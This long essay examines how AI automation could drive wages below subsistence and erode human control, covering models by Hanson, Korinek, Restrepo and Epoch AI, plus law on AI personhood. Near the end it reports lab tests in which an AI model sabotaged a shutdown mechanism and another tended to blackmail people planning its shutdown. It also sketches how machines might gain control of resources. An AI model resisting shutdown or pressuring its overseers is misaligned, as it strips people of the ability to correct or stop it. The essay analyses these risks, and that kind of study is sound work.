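The economist Robin Hanson worked through the consequences in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He thought AI might prove too hard to design, so he imagined that engineers would instead scan a human brain, model its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. This "upload", which he later called an em, would act like the original person even though nobody understood how it thought.

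In Hanson's scenario, somebody might offer to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which requires it to earn enough to live on and to repay the loan for its hardware. As long as contract lawyers earn more than this, she has reason to accept another copy, and each new copy lowers their pay a little. Even if other uploads refuse such terms, one willing lawyer can supply the whole market. Pay therefore falls to about the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of the same woman.

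Hanson saw two points at which wages might stop falling. Uploads might decide that wages were too low to make further copies worthwhile, or wages might reach subsistence cost, which for an upload is mainly hardware and energy. He expected wages to end up near subsistence cost, because the uploads willing to work for the least would make the most copies and investors would seek them out.

A company that runs a language model does not need such consent, so only the second floor applies. The company receives the pay. Competition between companies pushes the price of the work down towards the cost of running the model, though a company with the only good model could charge far more. Hanson noted that a family of copies might likewise limit its numbers to recover the cost of its training.

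Hanson's premise has not held, since general AI software arrived before anyone had emulated a human brain. He also predicted in a footnote that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because the first uploads would lack good bodies, and that prediction has held up better.

### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson later turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The economy's output is

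Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories and roads, and M is ordinary computers. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. For example, 1% more labour raises output by α%. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to less than one, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output.

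His main addition is to split labour in two:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. The plus sign does much of the work in the model, because it makes a machine worker a perfect substitute for a human one. While machine workers are too expensive, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep adding them until the last one earns only what it costs to own:

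w = P × (r + d)

In this equation, w is the yearly wage, P is the price of the hardware for one worker, r is the interest rate, and d is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value because newer hardware is cheaper. People compete for the same jobs, so they also earn w. If the interest rate is constant and hardware prices halve every two years, wages also halve every two years.

The growth rate of output changes too. Let a be the yearly growth of general technology and h the growth of the human population. Then:

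growth before machine workers = (a + α × h + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ)

growth after = (a + (α + γ) × d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson takes 1% for a and 1.5% for h, and his two-year halving makes d about 35%. With these values, machine workers raise output growth from 4.3% a year to 45%, which shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. If the three exponents are each a fifth larger, the doubling time with machine workers falls to less than six months.

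The result depends heavily on falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, d would be zero and the second equation would give growth of 4.3%, the same as before machine workers. *Discussion*, a comment by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) on another economist's paper, shows that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% around 2000 to 8% by 2013. With d at 8%, output would double about every five years. Graphics chips, which do most AI work, have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits.

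Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, the doubling time would fall from 16 years to 13 months if machines took over less than a twentieth of labour's role. Because such a small change has such a large effect, the direction of the result is more credible than the numbers.

A more realistic version of the model ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Each job they take makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The model therefore predicts an early phase like the past two centuries, when wages rose as machines improved, so that history is not evidence against a later fall. The change from one phase to the other could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of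 job types to three quarters in four years.

### When a machine costs less than food and shelter

As an illustration, suppose a machine that can do a person's job costs $300,000 a year, this cost halves every year, and a person needs $10,000 a year to survive.

| Year | Yearly cost of a machine worker |
|---|---|
| 0 | $300,000 |
| 1 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 |
| 3 | $37,500 |
| 4 | $18,750 |
| 5 | $9,375 |

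The machine undercuts human subsistence after about five years. In general the wait is

t = T × log₂(C / S)

where T is the time the cost takes to halve, C is the starting cost and S is human subsistence. Here C / S is 30, and log₂ 30 is about 4.9. The starting cost matters surprisingly little: a machine that cost $3 million at first would need only about three years more. The halving time matters a great deal, and at Hanson's two years per halving the wait would be nearly ten.

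After two years, a machine can do the job of a worker who earns $75,000 for the same price. For the next three years, she can keep her job by accepting lower pay. After that, any wage low enough to undercut the machine is too little for her to live on.

The cost of a machine cannot keep halving forever, because it needs electricity. A machine that drew ten kilowatts around the clock would use $8,760 worth of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. More efficient chips would reduce that bill, but cheaper ones would not. If the machine drew 20 kilowatts, its cost would never fall to the cost of human subsistence without better efficiency or cheaper power.

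Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimates that employing people will remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation falls by 50% a year. Twenty years of such declines would reduce the cost about a millionfold, so automating some of these tasks must be extremely expensive relative to the small amount of human work it saves. A general model that needs only new instructions could avoid much of that expense.

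### An economy that doubles in weeks

*The Age of Em* (2016), a book by Hanson, describes a society of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. He expects that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Ems might work 12 hours of their day. Short-lived copies, made in the morning and ended or retired by evening, would do most of the work.

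Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, partly because of a historical pattern he describes in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. Each new era grew roughly 70 to 250 times faster than the last. Another jump of that size would mean an economy that doubles every three weeks to three months, though two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third.

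His other, better reason is that ems would remove a limit on growth. The industrial economy can make machines faster than it can train people to use them, so each extra machine adds less. With ems, factories could make workers as fast as they made equipment. The economy could then grow as fast as factories could reproduce themselves, a rate Hanson estimates from how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

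This source of growth differs from the one in his model, where most of the growth came from falling computer prices. It also requires the machines to do far more. To double in weeks, the em economy would need mines, power stations and chip plants that also doubled in weeks, so Hanson's estimate assumes much of the independence step that present AI has not achieved.

He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and other AI that is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. The second assumption has failed. The economics of copying does not depend on it, but much of the book's social detail does, because that detail assumes ems are human minds with human habits. The economist Bryan Caplan disputed even the assumption of human habits in a review for Econlib (2016). He asked why employers who can choose whom to copy would not choose humble workaholics with hardly any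 personal life. Such ems would behave much less like ordinary people than Hanson supposes.

An em economy would not naturally expand into space. Hanson expects a typical em to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so a seven-month voyage to Mars would feel to it like nearly 600 years. He expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and have strong reasons not to travel. They could fill nearly every job on Earth and leave the rest of the solar system empty, at least for the year or two he expects their era to last.

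### Why having a job does not guarantee a living

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or clean two rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. Total output is therefore higher if the person cleans and the machine writes.

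The person's wage depends on how scarce machines are. If a report sells for $20 and there are few machines, an hour of machine time is worth $200. Cleaning a room by machine then costs $100, so a person can charge nearly that much. If owners copy the machine until an hour costs $1, cleaning a room by machine costs 50 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, but can no longer earn more than 50 cents an hour. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues more generally that comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade but puts no lower limit on the wage.

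### A race between automation and investment

A better argument for high wages is that machines may never be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain line, which rises over time, and only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any of them holds back the rest. People earn more than machines of equal ability as long as

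K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If machines can do 90% of tasks, people remain scarce only if the economy has more than nine units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99%, it needs more than 99. When automation overtakes investment, people crowd into the few tasks left to them, and their wages collapse to what machines earn for the same work.

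Wages can rise for ever if complex tasks never run out and the share of them left to people shrinks slowly enough. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, that share must shrink by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by about 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9% a year, and slows it beyond that.

A rough comparison suggests that this race could be close. The share of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that the best AI agent failed to complete acceptably has been shrinking by about 37% a year. Automation of all work could be slower, because such projects are a small part of the economy and employers take time to adopt AI. But even at half the 37% rate, automation would slightly exceed the limit in the example.

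If there is a most complex task that people can do, and machines can eventually do it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five. In both cases, wages collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, this happens after about three years, even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. Wages also collapse in another simulation, where a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people, but they start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up. A few years of falling wages would therefore not show whether the economy was heading for full automation.

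Human brains are finite, so the tasks people can do probably have an upper limit. Korinek and Suh offer a more plausible idea, that societies may reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough such jobs would also keep wages growing, even after machines could do them.

### What a person saves in computing

Pascual Restrepo, who earlier worked with Daron Acemoglu to measure how factory robots affected American wages, reaches a less gloomy result about full automation. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work and literature supplementary. Computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people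 may work alongside them, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses. At most, a worker earns

wage = output from one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If a worker charged more than it would cost to have a computer do the job, a computer would do it instead. This cap on wages stays fixed while output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

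Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, the world's 8.2 billion human brains have 82,000 to 8 million times the capacity of its computers. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times just to match them, which could take a while.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share. But their data come from economies where most work still required people, so the data are a poor guide to full automation.

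Restrepo argues that even full automation would leave workers as a group earning at least as much as they did before it, because some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than in it, the economy could produce more by moving them there. The argument fails if production also needs something scarce that computers cannot make, since the zone would then have to outbid the AI economy for it. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with none, so today's workers, who already benefit from partial automation, could still lose.

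Wages keep falling in Hanson's model but settle at a fixed level in Restrepo's, mainly because production requires different inputs in each. Hanson's machine workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they use, so each worker adds less to output. Production in Restrepo's model requires only computing power and people.

### Land, energy and human company

Real production also needs land, minerals and energy. Epoch AI adds land to an equation much like Hanson's:

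Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

W is land, which is fixed in supply, and the three exponents add up to one. If labour and capital both grow n times and technology doesn't change, wages change by a factor of n^(−c). With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a ten-billionfold expansion cuts them to a tenth of their original level. Scarce land therefore lowers wages slowly in an economy that doubles every 15 years. In one that doubled every month, ten-billionfold growth would take less than three years, though shortages would probably slow growth before then.

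Better technology can offset this for a time, but hardly for ever. Epoch AI calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed resource rules out the scenario in which wages rise for ever. When that resource accounts for a tenth of output in their simulation, wages peak after about ten years.

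Limited land and energy would slow the growth of machines too, but that would not necessarily protect people. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. If machine owners can pay more for the land than farmers can, food becomes more expensive while wages fall.

Demand for human company could keep some wages high. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch sport partly because human athletes struggle and win. Hanson allows that some customers may like the status of having a human servant. If such work kept a fifth of labour's original role in Hanson's growth model, the economy would double in 27 months instead of 18, and human wages would rise with output. But as Moravec recognized, people cannot live by serving one another unless some of them have income from the machines.

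Checking what machines do could also remain a human job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification. It predicts that firms which deploy AI agents faster than people can check them will produce "counterfeit utility", work that looks valuable but isn't. Checking will remain a valuable job for people only while machines cannot reliably check each other.

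### Who gets the output

The results so far from Hanson, Korinek and Suh, Restrepo and Epoch AI are mainly about wages. They do not show that machines would hold the economy's resources, which dominance requires. As Hanson stressed from the start, people could lose their wages and still grow richer if they owned the machines or lent money for new ones.

The economist Anton Korinek had addressed ownership more directly before his work with Suh. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), he treats people and machines in the same way. Both supply labour and absorb resources that maintain them and increase their numbers, such as food and housing for people and electricity and spare parts for machines. Economists usually call what people absorb consumption and what machines absorb investment, but Korinek argues that the difference is only one of perspective.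 Absorbing resources does not require consciousness; computer viruses, for example, already do it.

In the simplest version of his model, output is

Y = T^c × (p × H + q × M)^(1−c)

T is a fixed resource such as land, H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, p and q are their productivities, and c is the fixed resource's share of output. Each human needs s to survive and each machine needs m. The frontier is the set of stable combinations of human and machine populations that the economy can support without waste. Starting from an economy of people alone, machines allow more people to live only if

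(1 − c) × q / m > p / s

Below this threshold, machines compete with people for land, and every machine uses resources that could have supported people. Above it, a machine produces more than it uses, and the surplus can support more people. With c at 0.2, a machine must be at least 25% more productive than a person per unit of upkeep to reach the threshold.

Suppose that machines are twice as productive as people per unit of upkeep and that people alone would number 1 billion. These numbers are invented too. The two ends of the frontier then look like this:

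| | No machines | Best case for people | Best case for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 billion | 2.6 billion | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 3.9 billion | 16 billion |
| Human wage, as a share of subsistence | 80% | 50% | 40%, if anyone were left |
| Land rent per person, as a share of subsistence | 20% | 50% | 0 |

The last two columns assume the same technology, and wages are below subsistence in both. The difference is who owns the land. In the best case for people, they own it and collect all the rent, while machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek remarks that the machines could even be legally free in this case, because they would have no money. In the best case for machines, the rent maintains machines, leaving humans with wages they could not survive on.

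Korinek follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that a population grows until each member has just enough to live on. This assumption fits machines better than people, because firms build machines whenever it is profitable, while birth rates have fallen in rich countries. In the best case for people, if the human population stayed at 1 billion, each person's income would rise by about four fifths, to 1.8 times subsistence, even though wages would fall from 80% of subsistence to 50%.

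In the model, an economy does not need human customers, because machines can use what they produce, such as more chips and power stations. This also answers Moravec's worry that robots would fill warehouses with goods nobody could afford. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek's later version, describes the possibility of an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines".

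If machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek finds that the human population and the value of human labour both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, so that the economy stays at the outcome most favourable to them; machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that people live on; or machines depend on human labour for something essential, as Butler's clover depended on the bumblebee. The second condition looks doubtful on Earth, where people and machines both need energy and space, and the third would end once machines could maintain and copy themselves, which leaves the first. Korinek suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some property rights for them, or steering technology towards what suits them.

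He thinks machines could move the economy away from the human end without force, by accumulating resources through greater productivity or patience, or by outwitting the people they deal with. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his view that algorithms already determine whether companies succeed or fail, much as employees do. He also regards technology companies as forerunners of such agents, because they accumulate wealth while shareholders have little control over them. His other signs that the change may have begun, expensive land in Silicon Valley and a falling labour share, are weaker because both have ordinary explanations, such as planning rules and the market power of large firms.

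Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself. Workers' savings help to finance new machines, so automation that cuts wages too quickly may run short of money. What they call breakaway happens when

savings from machine and capital income ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

Edhan and Hellman prove that a shift of income towards machines can make automation self-financing even while it lowers total output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which capital and artificial labour earn 60. Their owners save 40% of that income, or 24 units, but continued automation costs 25, so it still needs one unit from workers. Further automation then reduces output to 98, perhaps because the new machines are not very good, but raises the owners' income to 66 and the cost of continued automation to 26. The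 owners now save 26.4 units, so automation no longer needs workers' money.

After breakaway, workers could no longer slow automation by spending their savings or investing them elsewhere, but the owners of the machines still could, as long as the owners were still people and still had the power to decide.

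## Whether human owners and voters keep control

In Korinek's model, people can live alongside ever more productive machines in the long run only by keeping all the property. Every data centre and robot already has an owner, and voters could tax those owners, as Moravec proposed. But people would have to keep enforcing this arrangement even though nobody needed them any longer.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human owners and voters might lose control even if no machine ever tried to seize power. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. These systems have also needed people to function, which has kept them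 roughly in line with human interests even when nobody was directing them. AI removes that need, which also weakens people's deliberate influence, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers back.

### What institutions need people for

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers spend those wages. If machines do the work, the machines' owners will have that money to spend instead, and firms will make what the owners want, even if nobody wishes ordinary people harm. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford what they need. For many years, people could mistake a relative loss for prosperity.

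Culture depends on people because a belief or a song survives only if they remember it and pass it on. Many harmful ideas have survived, but one that ruins everybody who holds it eventually has no one left to pass it on. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise for one another, so an idea might spread because it benefits the firms that run them, regardless of its effect on people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work conflicts with human values, those values could lose influence even though every team still includes a person.

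States have depended on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated police would not face such refusals unless someone had designed the machines to refuse.

### From automated firms to government policy

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop that runs through tax revenue:

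1. Firms replace staff with AI, so their wage bills fall and their profits rise.
2. The state collects less from wages and more from company profits.
3. Spending on citizens brings in less revenue than it used to, and spending on AI companies brings in more.
4. Officials favour the companies, which could also move abroad if offended.
5. Automation becomes cheaper and easier, and more firms replace their staff.

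The second step is far from complete. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's state revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a training course costs the state $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects an extra $900 a year and recovers its money in about 11 years. If AI reduces the rise in pay to $500, the state collects only $150 a year and needs 67 years. The same $10,000 might instead help to pay for a power line that adds $5,000 a year to a data centre's profits. At a tax rate of 20%, the state would recover its money in ten years. A finance ministry would therefore prefer the power line even if it had nothing against education.

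Losing control in one area speeds up its loss in others. Richer companies can spend more on lobbying and on persuading voters, and a government that depends on those companies is less likely to stop them. People now use one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate firms or journalists expose a minister. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all these institutions over the same period, leaving none strong enough to correct the others.

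The fourth step is the least certain, because officials in a democracy need votes as well as revenue. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most rich countries they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old. For the loop to work, companies or officials would have to shape how people vote, or elections would have to matter less. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but cannot show that it will happen.

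They also leave out most of the resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their feedback loops only make matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the AI arrives. The criticism is fair, and Čapek's rioting workers were more realistic in that respect. But resistance can fail, as theirs did, and a government might respond to unrest by buying automated police.

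### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens to work. A ruler who can sell oil gains little by educating people, and people who pay little tax have less to bargain with. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine call AI's likely version of this the intelligence curse. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out and could also replace the people who still run an oil state.

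Drago and Laine suggest watching a state's sources of income for signs of the resource curse, but in the figures they give, Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo look almost the same by that measure. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in Congo. Yet Norway's national fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, while an estimated 73.5% of people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The countries also differ in much besides revenue.

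Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to whether autocrats face a credible threat of revolt, which leads them to build clinics with money they would otherwise keep.

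On this account, Omanis did well because they could threaten their ruler, even though the state lived mainly on oil. Norwegians had votes, and their government invested the oil money on their behalf. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, which seems right and is the most worrying part of their case. Their reply about Norway is weaker. They say that few countries are as well governed and that freedom has been declining worldwide. They also quote the economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it found oil. But a fair number of rich countries have all of these today, before AI does most of their work. Drago and Laine also cite research which found that discovering oil made most countries less democratic, but not those that were already quite democratic.

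Norway still collects most of its revenue from other sources, so it doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people. The small Gulf monarchies come closer, and Moravec used them as his model for robot pensions. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and outnumber citizens by about eight to one, yet citizens hold the wealth and the foreigners have almost no political power. Doing most of the work evidently does not give a group control. But these governments can deport a foreign worker who causes trouble and recruit another, while software that runs the ministries would be much harder to remove.

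### Owners who do no work

Landlords, heirs and pensioners have lived off property for centuries, and courts protect the property of people who don't work as readily as that of people who do. This suggests that people could retire and live off the income from machines they own.

Kulveit and colleagues answer with the example of the English landed aristocracy, whose property did not preserve its power once industry became the main source of wealth. In the 1870s great landowners still dominated Parliament. Cheap American grain then cut their rents, Parliament introduced heavier death duties in 1894, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. This happened without anyone confiscating the estates, and many of the families are still rich. The example therefore supports both sides, because property kept the families comfortable for generations but did not keep them in control.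 The people who took power from them also owned property and wanted the courts to keep protecting it.

Machines, or whoever commands them, might respect human property for a similar reason, if trade were worth more to them than theft. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this kind of bargain between a strong party and a weak one. Property rights support it only while continued trade is worth more to the strong party than breaking the agreement, though institutions can help by making conflict costly. In simplified form, the strong party keeps trading if

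V > G − C

where V is the value of all future trade, G is what it would gain by taking everything, and C is the cost of the conflict.

Suppose trade with people is worth 5 units a year to the strong party, or 100 in total if it discounts the future at 5% a year. If it took everything, it would gain 300 units but lose 250 in the conflict. The net gain of 50 is less than 100, so it keeps trading. If machines then learn to do most of what people do, and trade falls to 1 unit a year, the total value of trade falls to 20 and the strong party does better by taking everything. If it would lose 290 units in the conflict instead, the net gain would be only 10, and it would keep trading. People could raise the losses from conflict by keeping control of the chips and data centres that AI runs on, which according to the paper would maintain their leverage.

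In this simple version, human property law does not protect people once V is close to zero and they cannot make the strong party worse off. They then have to rely on the strong party caring about them, or on laws that still bind it after people can no longer enforce them.

### Machines that do what their owners want

The owners' best defence would be AI that cares about their interests. A loyal AI manager would look after an owner's money, spot attempts to cheat her and warn her if she was losing control. If most machines were like this, V would hardly matter. This reply is stronger than the appeal to history because it doesn't depend on people staying useful.

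But loyalty to one owner does not protect everyone. If each firm tells its AI to beat the competition, obedient machines will produce the same race that trapped Butler's mill owners. Obedient machines will also do nothing for people who own none, unless their owners tell them to or the law requires it.

Loyal machines could still end up making the decisions, because firms want fewer mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite a model in which several people or machines check a decision in turn. Each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one, and the fewest errors remain when the last to check has the highest value of

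chance of correcting an error ÷ chance of introducing one

Suppose a fifth of draft decisions are wrong, and a manager and an AI review each draft in turn. The manager corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and spoils 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 50% and spoils 10% has a ratio of only 5, so the manager should go last, and about 11% of decisions end up wrong. A better AI that corrects 80% and spoils 2% has a ratio of 40. If it goes last, about 4% end up wrong. If the manager goes last, 7% do, which is more than the 5.6% that the AI would leave wrong without a manager. A firm with an AI this good makes more mistakes if it gives a person the final say.

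A manager who delegates work to machines could still decide what counts as a mistake. An owner who sets the goals and can change them keeps control, much as the owner of a thermostat does. But an owner who never reviews the work may not notice when the results stop matching the goals.

The economists Hadfield and Koh see a similar problem in markets where AI agents shop, bargain and sign contracts for people. In a large market, the agents' random errors roughly cancel out. But if most agents favour the same marketplace, or a seller learns to manipulate them, prices stop reflecting what people want, and consumer choice gives people less control. Pricing algorithms in laboratories and real markets have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners.

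Easier coordination among AI agents could also let a few huge firms replace many specialised ones. Copies of one agent would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of share value vanished within 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh present most of this as open questions, since nobody has yet seen an economy in which AI agents do much of the trading.

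### Whether the law can forbid machines to own things

The law generally treats AI systems as property, and several American states have passed laws denying them legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022. Its advocate, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman (2026) in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and by June five more states had bills pending. In September a Kentucky legislator was introducing another, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

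These votes are some of the opposition that Jedlička found missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*, although few of the legislators had machine ownership in mind. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects. Ohio's bill addresses machine ownership more directly and would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or getting married (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

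In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run and which could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that even the most autonomous kind would need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations. After objections, the government decided to change this part of the bill, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' fears that it would let AI do harm with impunity. Delaware, where many large American companies register, is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, according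 to Hoel and Aguirre (2026) in *The Rights Monster*.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to let machines hold some property. When an AI agent breaks a contract, the injured party needs someone to sue. Hadfield and Koh describe two solutions. The state could require a registered person or company to answer for each agent. But courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars can foresee little of what it will do. Alternatively, the agent could be a legal person, as a corporation is. It would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

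Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that societies can split personhood into separate rights and duties, so an agent could make contracts and be held responsible for them without gaining other rights. Hoel and Aguirre believe that almost any right would lead to more, beginning with companies that contain only machines, and want a human in control of every AI system. Both could be right, because the law can grant these rights separately, but an agent with money can hire lobbyists to seek the rest.

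A ban on machines owning property may matter less than either side supposes, because machines could still make decisions about property that humans legally own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes AI-run corporations with human owners, mentions that an owner might reward an AI for running a company well by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. A ban would allow this, since the AI would legally own nothing. The paper answers the charge that its proposal would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that the money from automation has to go somewhere and that the remedies will have to be political. Kulveit and colleagues likewise regard limits on AI ownership as stopgaps.

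### Rule by machines or by the people who own them

Most of these dangers could arise even if humans stay in control. *Human-AI Mutualism* argues that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the strong party, and everyone else's fate depends on how much those people care. *The Intelligence Curse* expects a few companies and states to take most of the gains, and people to control them "at least for a while". It also warns that today's distribution of power could become permanent, since nobody could rise by working. Even AI personhood could serve human owners. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument that owners could divide a business among many AI companies with hardly any money in each, leaving little for people they harmed to claim.

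For someone with no shares and no job, rule by machines might feel much the same as rule by the machines' owners. Rule by owners is less likely to last, because people die, quarrel, and sometimes give in to shame or public anger. Only rule by machines would make machines the dominant form of life, but a company with six shareholders and no staff could look the same from outside whether the shareholders or the machines controlled it.

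The clearest test of control is what happens when owners and machines disagree. The six shareholders would be in control if they ordered the company to close a profitable factory and it stayed closed, but not if the order had no effect or the AI talked them out of every such order. Hadfield and Koh mention early signs of resistance in laboratory tests: an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. The researchers remained in charge, so these tests are evidence about the models' motives but not yet about their power to resist people. Even a shareholder whose orders were obeyed would have about as little freedom as the driver of Butler's train if she could stop the machines only by ruining herself.

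Changes of ownership would provide evidence on a larger scale. When a founder dies or a company is sold, the new owners usually want something different, and economists could measure whether the company's behaviour changes. If AI-run firms carried on as before through years of such changes, their shareholders would be figureheads. What the economy produces is weaker evidence. Palaces and private space missions would suggest that humans were in control, but constant building of chip plants and power stations could mean either that machines were serving themselves or that their owners were investing for the long term.

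Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. That would show how much the economy depends on machines, but national accounts cannot record who would prevail if people and machines disagreed. So far people nearly always do, and the managers who replaced content moderators with software could still hire them back. If ownership narrows to a few people, the machines would have fewer people to persuade or outlast, but those owners would have the most to lose and might watch the machines more closely.

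## Whether competition makes AI systems evolve against human interests

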